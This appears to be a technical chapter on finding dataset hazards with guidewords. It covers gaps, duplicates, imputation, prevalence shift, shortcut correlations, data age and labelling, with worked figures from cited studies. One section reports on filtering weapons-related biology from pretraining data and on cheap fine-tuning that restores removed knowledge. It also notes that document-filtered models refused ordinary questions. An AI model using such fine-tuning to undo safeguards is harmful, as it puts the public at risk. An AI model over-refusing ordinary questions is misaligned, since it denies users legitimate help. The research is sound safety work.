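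A guideword can also leave unclear what the data are being compared with. In the diabetes worksheet, "more" means that too many patients have a high BMI, but the worksheet does not include the intended share. High BMI is common in people with type 2 diabetes, so the data may match the clinic's patients quite well. In that case the data are representative but unbalanced, and without a written intent the team cannot tell whether the imbalance is a deviation.

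None of the three schemes has a pair for unwanted correlation, where two things go together in the data for a reason that will not hold in use. Suppose one clinic treats most of the heavier patients and has a faulty blood-pressure monitor that reads too high. The range of BMI values looks normal, and so does the number of patients from each clinic. The problem is in the relation between clinic, weight and diagnosis, which an analyst applying guidewords to one feature at a time would have no reason to check.

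A team could make the relation between features the parameter. If the intent were "the diagnosis depends on the patient's health", the guideword "as well as" would give the deviation "the diagnosis also depends on the clinic". A team could discuss the 190 pairs formed by twenty features in a couple of days, but 14,000 features form almost 98 million pairs, which is too many to discuss. Software can calculate correlations for all of them, although someone who knows the clinics would still have to judge which are unwanted.

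Leakage between splits is easier to add. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) also applies guidewords to dataset requirements, and includes "independence" among the properties it takes from the road-vehicle standard ISO/PAS 8800. Datasets lose independence when, for example, developers split consecutive video frames between the training and test sets. The paper reports that cars revisited the same places across the splits of two well-known driving datasets, and that the measured performance of mapping models fell significantly when researchers separated the locations. The standard's definition of completeness, as given in the paper, includes both missingness and coverage.

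For a guideword study, the node would be the splitting step and the parameter would be the overlap between the sets. The intended overlap is zero, so "more" is the natural guideword. The deviation can be surprisingly common in medical data. Suppose that each patient has ten visits and that developers assign every visit at random, with 80% going to training and 20% to testing. The chance that a patient appears in both sets is:

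1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Nearly nine in ten patients would be in both sets, and the model could score well by recognising them. Assigning all of a patient's records to the same set prevents this. A guideword team could find the fault in a minute if "splitting" is one of its nodes. HILLS does not include splitting as a node, and the diabetes worksheet does not cover it.

### How well the method has been tested

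The diabetes study, HILLS and the data hazard proposal are illustrations by the people who devised them. None of the three compared teams with and without guidewords, counted the defects a team missed, or tested a predicted effect by changing the data and retraining a model. Philippa Ryan Conmy co-wrote both HILLS and the diabetes study, so those two examples are not independent.

Ryan Conmy and colleagues conclude that combining data repair with safety analysis is an effective way to identify and reduce risks. Their worksheet shows that guidewords can help organise the risks and link them to remedies. It is weaker evidence that guidewords help find risks, because the researchers had already described missing values and absent patient groups as problems before introducing the guidewords. The guidewords are more likely to have added the row on out-of-date BMI, but the paper does not record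 how anyone first thought of it.

The team could have checked some of the predictions with little work. According to the worksheet, too many high-BMI patients will make the model's predictions less accurate at low BMI. The team had a trained model and thousands of records, so it could have compared error rates at low and high BMI to see whether they differed, although proving that the imbalance caused the difference would have required retraining.

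A single worksheet is also a poor guide to what another team would produce. Guiochet observes that a HAZOP's success depends greatly on the analyst's ability and on how the team members interact, and that the results become questionable with too many or too few guidewords. Neither worked study records who attended the sessions or how long they lasted. The Club is unusual in reporting, in a footnote, that its 2020 HAZOP missed two kinds of failure.

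CV-HAZOP comes closest to a real test of the guidewords. The experts marked areas containing listed hazards in three sets of test images for stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras, and then ran six matching algorithms on the images. Overall, the algorithms made significantly more errors in the marked areas than in randomly placed areas of the same size, although the differences were not statistically significant for one algorithm. The guidewords had therefore led people to difficult conditions, which supports using them to find gaps in coverage. The test provides little evidence about training data, because the algorithms followed fixed matching procedures and were not retrained. It also had no comparison group of experts marking difficult areas without the checklist, who might have done just as well.

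In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), Zendel, Honauer and colleagues later used an improved version of the checklist to analyse datasets, again with stereo vision as the example. A comparable experiment for training data would plant known defects in a dataset, such as swapped labels, a missing patient group and duplicated patients. Several teams would then look for them, half with guidewords and half with an ordinary data-quality checklist. The experiment would need to record hours as well as defects found, because a method that takes nine experts a year is only worth using if it finds a good deal more than a checklist that takes an afternoon.

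## Missing and excess data

A dataset may be missing a whole kind of case, such as all images of dogs facing the camera, or a single value in an otherwise complete record. It may also contain extra copies of one case, or material that nobody meant to include. A team can find all of these problems with the standard guidewords if it applies them separately to cases, values, copies and content.

| Guideword | Possible deviation | Parameter to measure | Check |
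|---|---|---|---|
| No | No photographs show a dog from the front | Number of samples for each condition | Count samples against a written list of conditions |
| Less | Very few drone flights took place in freezing weather | Number of samples and model error for each condition | Test the model on each condition separately |
| Part of | Half the patients have no recorded weight | Share of missing values in each feature | Compare the share between clinics and patient groups |
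| More | One photograph appears 50 times | Number of copies of each distinct case | Search for identical and nearly identical records |
| As well as | Web text collected for general knowledge includes papers on altering dangerous viruses | Share of documents with unwanted content | Have experts read a random sample of the documents kept |

In the diabetes study, "more" meant too many patients of one kind. Here it means several copies of the same case.

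### Cases that never appear

Suppose that a condition occurs in a fraction p of all cases and that developers collect n cases independently. Each case lacks the condition with probability 1 − p, so the chance that the condition never appears is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If one street photograph in 10,000 shows a person in a wheelchair crossing the road, developers who collect 20,000 photographs might expect to get two. But the chance of getting none is:

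(1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135

The chance that none of the 20,000 photographs shows a wheelchair is about 13.5%. Developers would need about 30,000 photographs to reduce it to 5%, and even then they could be confident only of having at least one example, which is unlikely to teach a model much. The test set is more likely to contain no wheelchairs because it is smaller. If developers hold back 4,000 of the 20,000 photographs for testing, there is a 67% chance that none of them shows a wheelchair, in which case the test will not measure how the model handles one.

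The formula also holds only if the samples are independent, and photographs from the same drive are not. Suppose the 20,000 photographs come from 200 drives, and wildfire smoke is present throughout one drive in 10,000. The developers then have only 200 chances to encounter smoke, and the probability of missing it rises to 98%. A team should count drives as well as photographs.

Counting examples can also miss a lack of variety. Ryan Conmy and colleagues describe a hypothetical dataset in which every dog has a correct label and outline, but all the dogs are side-on. Even with enough dogs in the dataset, the detector might miss one facing the car. In another example, a drone's training data include a few flights below 0°C, but the other readings on those flights differ so much that the model cannot find a pattern. It might then judge a flight safe when ice or a cold battery could bring the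 drone down. For the guideword "less", the team should ask how varied the few examples are as well as how many there are.

Collecting more examples of a rare condition increases its share of the data, but it can also introduce an unwanted clue. If developers take all their extra wheelchair photographs outside one hospital, the model may learn to recognise the hospital entrance rather than the wheelchair.

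### Averages that hide a slice

When a model performs badly on a rare condition, its overall score may barely change. Suppose a slice, a subset of cases that share a feature, makes up 2% of a test set. The model is wrong on 40% of the slice and on 2% of everything else:

0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0276

The overall error is 2.76%, so the model would pass a requirement of 3%. Without the weakness in the slice, the overall error would have been 2%. A failure that affects two in five of these patients or pedestrians therefore adds only 0.76 percentage points to it.

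Testing the slice separately exposes the problem, but small slices give imprecise results. In a test set of 1,000 cases, 20 belong to the slice, and the model gets about eight of those wrong. Its true error rate on the slice could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. A team that cares about a slice needs to collect extra test cases for it.

A team can also fail to notice that a slice exists. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) attributes this to labels that are too coarse to capture differences between patients. One diagnosis can cover both an obvious form of a disease and a subtle, dangerous one. The paper found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets and describes three ways to look for such subsets. Experts can add finer labels, reviewers can search the model's mistakes for a pattern,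 or software can group similar images so the team can compare error rates between groups.

None of these is sure to work. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that dividing patients by recorded attributes cannot reveal a failure whose cause nobody recorded, such as a subtle difference in how a scanner produced the image. Grouping images by the model's own internal representation may not help either, because training tends to make a network insensitive to such differences.

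Once a team knows its slices, it can train the model to minimise the highest average loss on any slice, instead of the average loss over all cases. The model may then fit the few examples in a small slice too closely, or become less accurate on the other slices. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that such methods usually need some information about which slice each case belongs to, and medical records often lack it.

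### Why a value is missing

The right treatment for a missing value depends on why it is missing. Statisticians distinguish three situations:

- Values are missing completely at random when the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the patient, for example because a laboratory dropped some tubes.
- Values are missing at random when the chance depends only on information that the records do contain. Younger patients may skip more blood-pressure checks, but among patients of the same age, the missing readings resemble the recorded ones.
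- Values are missing not at random when the chance depends on the missing value itself, even after allowing for everything in the records. Patients with very high blood pressure may feel too ill to attend.

"Missing at random" is a confusing name because the gaps can follow a strong pattern, but developers can correct for that pattern using the recorded data.

They cannot do that when values are missing not at random. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a blood pressure of 120 and half have 160, so the true mean is 140. If half of the high readings are missing, the mean of the remaining readings is:

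(0.50 × 120 + 0.25 × 160) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 133

Developers who fill the gaps with this mean will record 133 for patients whose real pressure is 160. The sickest patients will look almost healthy in the completed table.

A team can compare the share of missing values across age groups or clinics, and a clear difference shows that the values are not missing completely at random. No calculation on the dataset alone can distinguish the other two situations, because that would require the missing values. Someone has to contact and measure a sample of the patients, or at least ask the clinic's staff why the gaps occur.

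A missing value can carry information about a patient's health, as the missed appointments did in the diabetes study. So can the presence of a value, since doctors tend to order a test when they already suspect a problem. Developers can preserve this information by adding a column that records whether each value was missing. The model then learns the hospital's habits as well as its patients' health, and if the hospital starts testing everyone, the column will no longer mean what it did in training.

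### Deleting records and filling gaps

The simplest way to deal with gaps is to delete every record that has one, but this can discard most of a dataset. If each of 20 features is missing 5% of its values independently, only 36% of records are complete. If more than half the values are missing, as in the diabetes data, fewer than one in a million would be complete. Real gaps tend to cluster, so some records would remain, but mostly those from the most thorough clinics.

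The alternative is imputation, and the crudest estimate is the mean of the recorded values. Suppose a feature has n entries, a fraction m of them are missing completely at random, and the recorded values have variance s². Each filled entry equals the mean, so it adds nothing to the sum of squared distances from the mean. Only the (1 − m)n recorded entries contribute:

New variance = (1 − m)n × s² ÷ n = (1 − m)s²

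If half the values are missing, the variance halves. The correlation with a fully recorded feature shrinks by a factor of √(1 − m), where m is the fraction of values missing, so a correlation of 0.60 would fall to about 0.42. A useful feature can therefore look unimportant because clinics seldom recorded it.

Better methods estimate missing values from the rest of the record. Nearest-neighbour imputation uses values from similar patients. Ryan Conmy and colleagues chose bag imputation, which trains additional models to predict each missing value, to avoid the bias from using one average for everybody. Predicted values can lack the scatter of real patients' data, which makes relations between features look stronger than they are, the opposite of the problem with mean filling. Developers can reduce this problem by filling the gaps several times with some random variation and comparing the resulting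 models.

Developers can check an imputation method by hiding some recorded values, estimating them and comparing the estimates with the originals. This check is useful, but it can give false reassurance when values are missing not at random. For example, a method that estimates blood pressure very well for patients who attend may estimate it poorly for those too ill to attend.

### Duplicates

Training usually minimises a model's average loss over all examples, so a case that appears k times has k times the influence of a case that appears once. In a set of 1,000 different photographs, each has 0.1% of the weight in the average. If a software fault adds 49 copies of one photograph, its weight rises to 50 ÷ 1,049, or 4.8%. If that photograph has a wrong label, the error gets the same extra weight.

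Repetition is harder to judge when the records are genuine. Each visit has its own row in the diabetes data, so long-standing patients contribute many rows and new patients only a few. Ryan Conmy and colleagues noted that this might introduce bias. Deleting identical rows would not remove the imbalance, because a patient's readings can differ between visits. Developers could instead weight each row by one over the patient's number of visits, so that every patient counts equally. But if clinicians will use the model at every visit, frequent attenders will also supply most of the cases it is used on, and this weighting would make the training data less like those cases. The team has to decide whether the unit is a patient or a visit before it can interpret the guideword "more".

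Removing duplicates is already established practice for large language models, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how such methods could serve censorship. It is difficult to decide how similar two items must be to count as duplicates. A strict rule misses a copied article with a new headline, but a loose one could delete one of two scans taken a month apart that differ slightly because a tumour has grown.

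### Unwanted content

Language models first learn from a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Developers want a model to learn biology from this text, but the text can also include material that would help someone make a biological weapon. The guideword "as well as" clearly applies here, and researchers have tested the material's effect by training models with and without it.

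In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To filter the training data, they used another language model to extract 6,178 suspicious terms from scientific papers. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. The weak filter did the same in that stage, but in a shorter final stage it passed the flagged documents to a second model, which kept those it classified as safe. Even when used throughout training, this two-step filter added less than 1% to the computing needed.

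Hazardous knowledge was measured with questions from WMDP-Bio, a test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The questions come in two versions: one shows the model four choices, and the other scores each answer separately so that the model cannot compare them. Random guessing gives 25% on both.

| Training data | Hazard questions, choices shown | Hazard questions, choices hidden | Average of general tests |
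|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering reduced the models' scores to roughly the level of guessing when the answer choices were hidden, and hardly changed their general ability. The models scored higher when the choices were shown, which may reflect some remaining knowledge or tricks for spotting a likely answer. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test. O'Brien and colleagues had removed the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, but other clues may remain.

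This is much stronger evidence than a worksheet entry, because the models had the same design and the same amount of training. The comparison is not quite perfect, because the filtered models had less text and had to train on some of it twice to reach 550 billion tokens. Filtering to correct an "as well as" deviation therefore introduced a small "more" deviation.

The filter also missed some hazardous documents and removed many harmless ones. On a labelled test set, the list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous documents. If 1% of the 410 million documents in the main stage were hazardous, missing 2% of those would leave about 82,000 in the data. Only 44% of the documents the list flagged in the test set were hazardous. When O'Brien and colleagues added the classifier to the main stage and set it to remove only documents it rated more likely than not to be hazardous, the share removed fell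 from 8.42% to 0.94%. Most of what the strong filter discarded was therefore probably ordinary science. They accept that this loss could affect the models in ways that standard tests do not detect.

### Whether the knowledge stays out

Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. But they could use hazardous information in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such a prompt.

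How much protection this gives depends on whether an attacker has to pay for data as well as computing. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for one such fine-tuning run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the greater obstacle, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. Where the data are public, that obstacle largely disappears. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, which made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good at predicting other sequences. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored the lost performance for under $80, even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters. They trained each model only once, which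 makes the differences between sizes uncertain but casts less doubt on the low cost.

More precise filtering may help. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal reduced medical performance to the level an unfiltered model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Scores in biology, which they wanted to keep, fell slightly. When they randomly flipped some of the filter's own labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective.

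Rathi and Radford also found a side effect of filtering documents. They trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, whereas the models trained with token removal learned the distinction well. A team that filters data should therefore check that the model can still recognise the subject it is supposed to avoid.

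Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by repeatedly adjusting the model during pretraining to make it worse at medical text. In a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to restore medical performance as after filtering alone. The reason for this resistance is disputed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that missing information may not be the only explanation for the *Deep Ignorance* results.

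Filtering also seems to work better for some kinds of content than others. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. This explanation is speculative, though it fits the results so far.

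Before applying "as well as" to content, a team needs a written definition of the content it does not want. O'Brien and colleagues used the existing WMDP-Bio test as their target instead of writing their own definition. Much of biology can serve both medicine and weapons, so any definition will exclude something useful. *Position* adds the political objection that the same filters can suppress any information that a developer or a government dislikes. The data requirement should therefore record who chose the excluded topics and why, so that a reviewer can challenge both the choice and the filter's accuracy.

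## Biased, wrongly distributed and out-of-date data

A dataset with no gaps, duplicates or unwanted content can still cause a model to make wrong predictions. It may contain too many sick patients, link a disease to the hospital that treated it, or describe a hospital as it was five years ago. People use "bias" for all of these problems, and also for missing groups and labels that measure the wrong thing. These problems have different causes and remedies, so a guideword team needs to examine them separately.

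### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let X be the input, such as a chest X-ray, and Y the label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of the two, and it can be written in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

P(Y | X) is the probability of pneumonia given a particular image, and P(X | Y) is the probability of that image given that the patient has pneumonia. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution between two sources of data. The main kinds differ in which part changes between training and use:

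- **Covariate shift**, where the inputs change: P_train(X) ≠ P_use(X), but P(Y | X) stays the same.
- **Prior probability shift**, or prevalence shift, where the class proportions change: P_train(Y) ≠ P_use(Y), but P(X | Y) stays the same.
- **Concept shift**, where the relation between inputs and labels changes: P_train(Y | X) ≠ P_use(Y | X).

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) attributes covariate shift to differences in scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations. Prevalence shift occurs when developers train a model at a specialist clinic, where many patients are ill, and doctors use it in general practice, where few are. Concept shift occurs when a hospital starts admitting patients it would previously have sent home. A change in annotation policy causes the same kind of shift, which *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls annotation shift.

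A team can use standard guidewords to identify all of these deviations. Applying "other than" to the source of the images leads the team to consider a different scanner, and applying "more" and "less" to the share of each class leads it to consider prevalence shift. For concept shift, the team could apply "other than" to the rule that connects inputs to labels, or "early" to the collection date if the rule has changed over time.

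Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish prevalence shift from covariate shift. Suppose a hospital's X-rays become cloudier in January. If more patients have pneumonia, the model should give higher probabilities of pneumonia, but if a new scanner makes every lung look cloudy, it should not. Real shifts also don't always fit one category. The new scanner would change P(Y | X) as well as P(X), because a cloudy image would no longer mean what it did in training. The worksheet therefore needs to include the suspected cause as well as the change in the numbers.

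### Correcting a score for prevalence

Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of ill and healthy people, and doctors then use it where only 5% of patients are ill. The model gives one patient a score of 0.8. If that score was a correct probability for the training data, and only the class proportions have changed, Bayes' theorem gives the correction:

Corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of illness in use ÷ odds of illness in training)

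The calculation is:

- Model's odds: 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4
- Odds of illness in training: 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1
- Odds of illness in use: 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053
- Corrected odds: 4 × 0.053 ≈ 0.21
- Corrected probability: 0.21 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 0.17

The patient's chance of being ill is about 17%, although the model's score is 0.8. In the training data, a score of 0.8 means that images like this one are four times as common among ill people as among healthy people. Suppose they occur in 40% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. Among 1,000 patients tested when the model is in use, 50 are ill and 950 are healthy, so 20 ill people and 95 healthy people have such images. Of these 115 people, 20 are ill, which is about 17%.

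The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so it keeps them in the same order but changes who crosses a fixed threshold. To flag patients who are more likely ill than healthy, a doctor would need a threshold of 0.95 on the uncorrected scores instead of 0.5.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect of changing class proportions on 30 medical image tasks. They tested neural networks on samples in which the largest class was up to ten times the size of the smallest. The gap between predicted and actual frequencies generally grew as the class proportions moved away from those in the balanced development test set. Recalibrating the networks with the expected class proportions kept this gap close to zero and reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%. Of 53 published works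 that used any of the same data, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

The method needs only an estimate of prevalence at the new hospital, and it still worked when Godau and colleagues added small errors to the estimates. It assumes that the disease causes how the image looks and that images of ill patients look the same in both places. The test samples came from the original datasets, so the experiment met the second assumption by design. A hospital with different scanners might gain less from the method.

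### Balance against representativeness

If 5% of a clinic's patients are ill, developers have to choose between a balanced training set, in which half the patients are ill, and a representative one, in which 5% are.

Developers often balance the classes in training data in the hope of a better model. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They made the classes equal in size by deleting cases from the larger class, duplicating cases in the smaller one, or using SMOTE, a method that creates artificial cases between existing ones. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

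None of the rebalancing methods improved the AUC, which measures how well the models rank patients by risk. It fell by 0.002 to 0.01. The methods also made the risk estimates less accurate, worsening the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, by 0.029 to 0.080.

The prevalence formula does not always repair this damage. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), the calibration error of models trained with SMOTE was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it. SMOTE changes what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is, so the shift is not only in prevalence. Isotonic recalibration, which adjusts the scores to match outcomes in separate data, reduced the error to 0.026, though the AUC also fell from 0.863 to 0.835. None of the 71 empirical studies in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reported a measure of calibration,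 so the problem is easy to miss.

Developers who only want to miss fewer ill patients can lower the decision threshold instead. To minimise the expected cost, a doctor should act when the probability of illness exceeds:

Cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If missing a case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05. The patient with a corrected probability of 0.17 should then have further tests, even though they are probably healthy.

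Oversampling is still right for dangerous cases that are too rare to learn from, as Adelard suggests, provided that the extra examples are new. Suppose a representative set of a million frames from a car's camera contains ten of a child running into the road, perhaps all from the same incident. Filming or simulating another 5,000 varied examples would give the model new information about how children move and look, whereas copying the ten frames 500 times would not. The results from Andersen and colleagues concern rebalancing existing records, so they are not evidence against collecting new ones.

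Ashmore and colleagues also note that adding inputs that are highly unlikely in use can make data more relevant, such as images altered to fool a model but labelled correctly. They warn that giving more weight to certain examples can be ineffective in deep networks trained for a long time, which is another reason to prefer adding new examples.

A team that oversamples should record both the natural and the altered proportions. Developers need to correct or recalibrate the model's scores before anyone reads them as probabilities. They also need a representative test set, because a test set full of running children will not show how often the car brakes unnecessarily on an empty road.

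### Correct totals and the wrong cue

A model can learn an unwanted correlation even when every total looks correct. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, with 10,000 from each hospital, pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and the same rate in men and women. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

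They trained a model on each group, then tested it on new patients from the same two hospitals and from a third source, in Indiana. The table compares the balanced group with the one in which Mount Sinai had nearly all the cases.

| | Balanced group | Skewed group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients from each hospital | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pneumonia cases in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases from Mount Sinai | 500 | 990 |
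| Cases from NIH | 500 | 10 |
| AUC at the same two hospitals | 0.739 | 0.899 |
| AUC in Indiana | 0.732 | 0.641 |

The model trained on the skewed data did much better in the usual test but worse elsewhere. With these proportions, ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76, which is higher than the balanced model achieved from the X-rays. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals, partly from metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

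The Indiana results are imprecise because that dataset had only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% confidence intervals for the two Indiana scores overlap, so the experiment provides only weak evidence that the skewed model was worse there than the balanced one. The fall from 0.899 to 0.641 within the skewed group is much clearer.

In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with a subtler cue. They trained models to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries, from photoacoustic scans of the calf, which map blood in tissue using laser pulses and ultrasound. Each training set had 48 healthy and 48 ill people, with 48 of the 96 examined on each of two scanners of the same model.

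They varied only the correlation between scanner and disease, which they measured with the phi coefficient, φ. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no correlation. With these fixed totals, the formula reduces to:

φ = (number of ill people examined on scanner 1 − 24) ÷ 24

When φ was 0, the models treated people from the two scanners about equally. Bias was already evident at 0.25, which corresponds to 30 ill people on scanner 1 and 18 on scanner 2. When φ was 1, the predictions depended entirely on the scanner. The marginal totals were the same for every value of φ.

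Bender and colleagues corrected the images for known scanner faults before training, but a network could still identify the scanner perfectly (AUC 1.0). The scanner was a much easier cue than the disease, for which the AUC was about 0.77. The test set had only 64 people, and the two scanners were different versions of the same scanner model, so the effect might be smaller between identical machines.

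A test set drawn from the same source usually contains the same correlation, so testing on it does not reveal the fault. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Restricting the training images to a single region did not prevent the problem. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a way that needs no images from a second hospital. The researchers hid the clinically relevant part of each chest X-ray, and every model trained on the PadChest dataset still performed better than chance. This shows that a model can use irrelevant parts of the image, but a team still has to find out which ones.

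### Guidewords for unwanted correlation

No standard guideword obviously prompts this deviation. The five that Qi and colleagues added for machine learning do not help either, because every image and label can be complete and correct even when the deviation is present.

Ashmore and colleagues treat a correlation between animals and backgrounds as a lack of completeness, which suggests the guideword "part of". A team would then look for missing combinations, such as healthy people examined on scanner 1. This works when φ is 1, because two of the four combinations are empty. When φ is 0.25, the models are already biased, but the team would find nothing missing because every combination has at least 18 people.

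The guideword "as well as" fits better, because the images contain evidence of the scanner as well as the disease. But whoever applies it still has to think of the scanner. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's X-rays were stored with inverted colours, and the inpatient wards used machines from another manufacturer. A network could tell the two departments apart perfectly, but Zech and colleagues noticed the difference only when they looked through the images by hand.

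A new guideword, such as "together with", would describe the deviation more plainly, as in "pneumonia together with Mount Sinai", and would be easy to explain to a newcomer. But it would also apply to many harmless or useful pairs, such as old age and heart disease, and would not help the team decide which pairs to suspect.

Making the correlation a parameter would probably help more than adding a guideword. A team could keep the number of pairs manageable by examining only how the label correlates with each sample's origin, such as the hospital, department, scanner and annotator. "More" then means a stronger correlation than intended. The intended correlation is usually zero for a scanner, but for age it should match the correlation among the patients on whom doctors will use the model.

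Software can help find these cues. Bender and colleagues trained a network to identify the scanner, and the same method can test whether other sources leave a detectable cue. If a network can identify the source and the source is correlated with the label, a disease model can improve its training score by using that cue. The test cannot find a cue whose source nobody recorded, so people still need to look at the images. Equalising the combinations of scanner and label removed the bias in their experiment, but it meant discarding some of the data. Neither imaging study used guidewords, so a team would need a trial to find out whether any of these words helps.

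### Data collected too early or too late

For the collection date, "early" means that the data predate a change that matters, and "late" means that they come from after the point when the model has to make its prediction. Zech and colleagues describe an example of "late". Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and many X-rays labelled with this condition already show the tube. A model could learn to detect the tube and then miss untreated patients in an emergency department. This is also an unwanted correlation, which the standard guideword "late" would prompt analysts to consider.

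Old data are the more familiar problem. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of old data in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, using records of 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. Their model estimated each child's probability of admission from information collected at triage, the first assessment on arrival. The sum of these probabilities was the predicted number of beds needed that day. They tested the model on five years of past records, first without retraining and then with retraining at intervals from a week to three years.

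| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, never retrained | 0.852 | 0.799 |
| AUC, retrained weekly | 0.851 | 0.838 |
| Bed error, never retrained | 2.73 | 10.6 |
| Bed error, retrained weekly | 2.47 | 1.78 |

By 2024, weekly retraining had recovered about three-quarters of the lost AUC and eliminated the increase in bed error. Monthly retraining used a quarter of the computing and was not significantly worse over the five years, with an average error of 2.73 beds compared with 2.57 for weekly retraining. A full retraining takes about five minutes on four Nvidia H100 GPUs and 64 CPU cores.

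The published bed errors look too small to be errors for single days. With about 187 visits a day, chance alone would make even a well-calibrated model of this accuracy miss by nearly four beds. The figures probably average out some of the daily variation, but the comparison between the models is still informative.

Prevalence shift explains only a small part of the decline. The admission rate rose from about 19.5% in the first year of data to 20.9% in 2024, or fewer than three extra admissions a day. Williams and colleagues found larger changes in how admission related to triage priority, the presenting complaint and other features, especially after Covid-19 cases rose in Western Australia in early 2022. Correcting the odds for the new admission rate would therefore have left most of the error.

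The error was also hard to detect from the AUC. Retraining every three years produced the same average AUC as weekly retraining, 0.843, but more than twice the bed error. A model can keep ranking patients correctly while its probabilities become too low, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC might run short of beds.

The same group found a similar pattern at a second Perth hospital, which treats adults and children. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports an average bed error over six years of 7.42 without retraining, 4.48 with quarterly retraining and 4.02 with half-yearly retraining. The difference between the two retraining schedules was not statistically significant. Even the retrained models became less accurate at predicting beds over time. Each retraining used all the earlier records,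 so recent changes may have had too little influence. Both studies are simulations in one city during a pandemic, and other hospitals may change more slowly.

The newest training data do not always give the best results. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained models on single years of Hong Kong hospital records and tested them all on patients from 2018. The AUC was 0.852 with data from 2008, 0.881 with data from 2013 and 0.878 with data from 2017. Ten-year-old records were still useful for ranking patients in Hong Kong, but in Perth the bed forecasts became significantly worse with retraining only every two months. A maximum age for data therefore needs to be based on tests at the place of use, including a measure of calibration.

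## Wrong, inconsistent and badly chosen labels

Retraining on recent records helps only if the labels in those records are right. An annotator may click the wrong button, annotators may tend to miss one kind of case, or competent people may disagree about the right label. The developers may also have labelled something other than what matters. HILLS lists "wrong label" as a single deviation at its labelling node, but these four problems affect a model differently and need different checks.

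| Deviation | Guideword and parameter | Example for a pedestrian detector | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | "Other than" applied to a single label | An annotator clicks the wrong button | Label a random sample again |
| Error that depends on the class or the input | "More" applied to the error rate in one class or condition | Annotators miss 40% of pedestrians at night and none by day | Compare error rates between classes and conditions |
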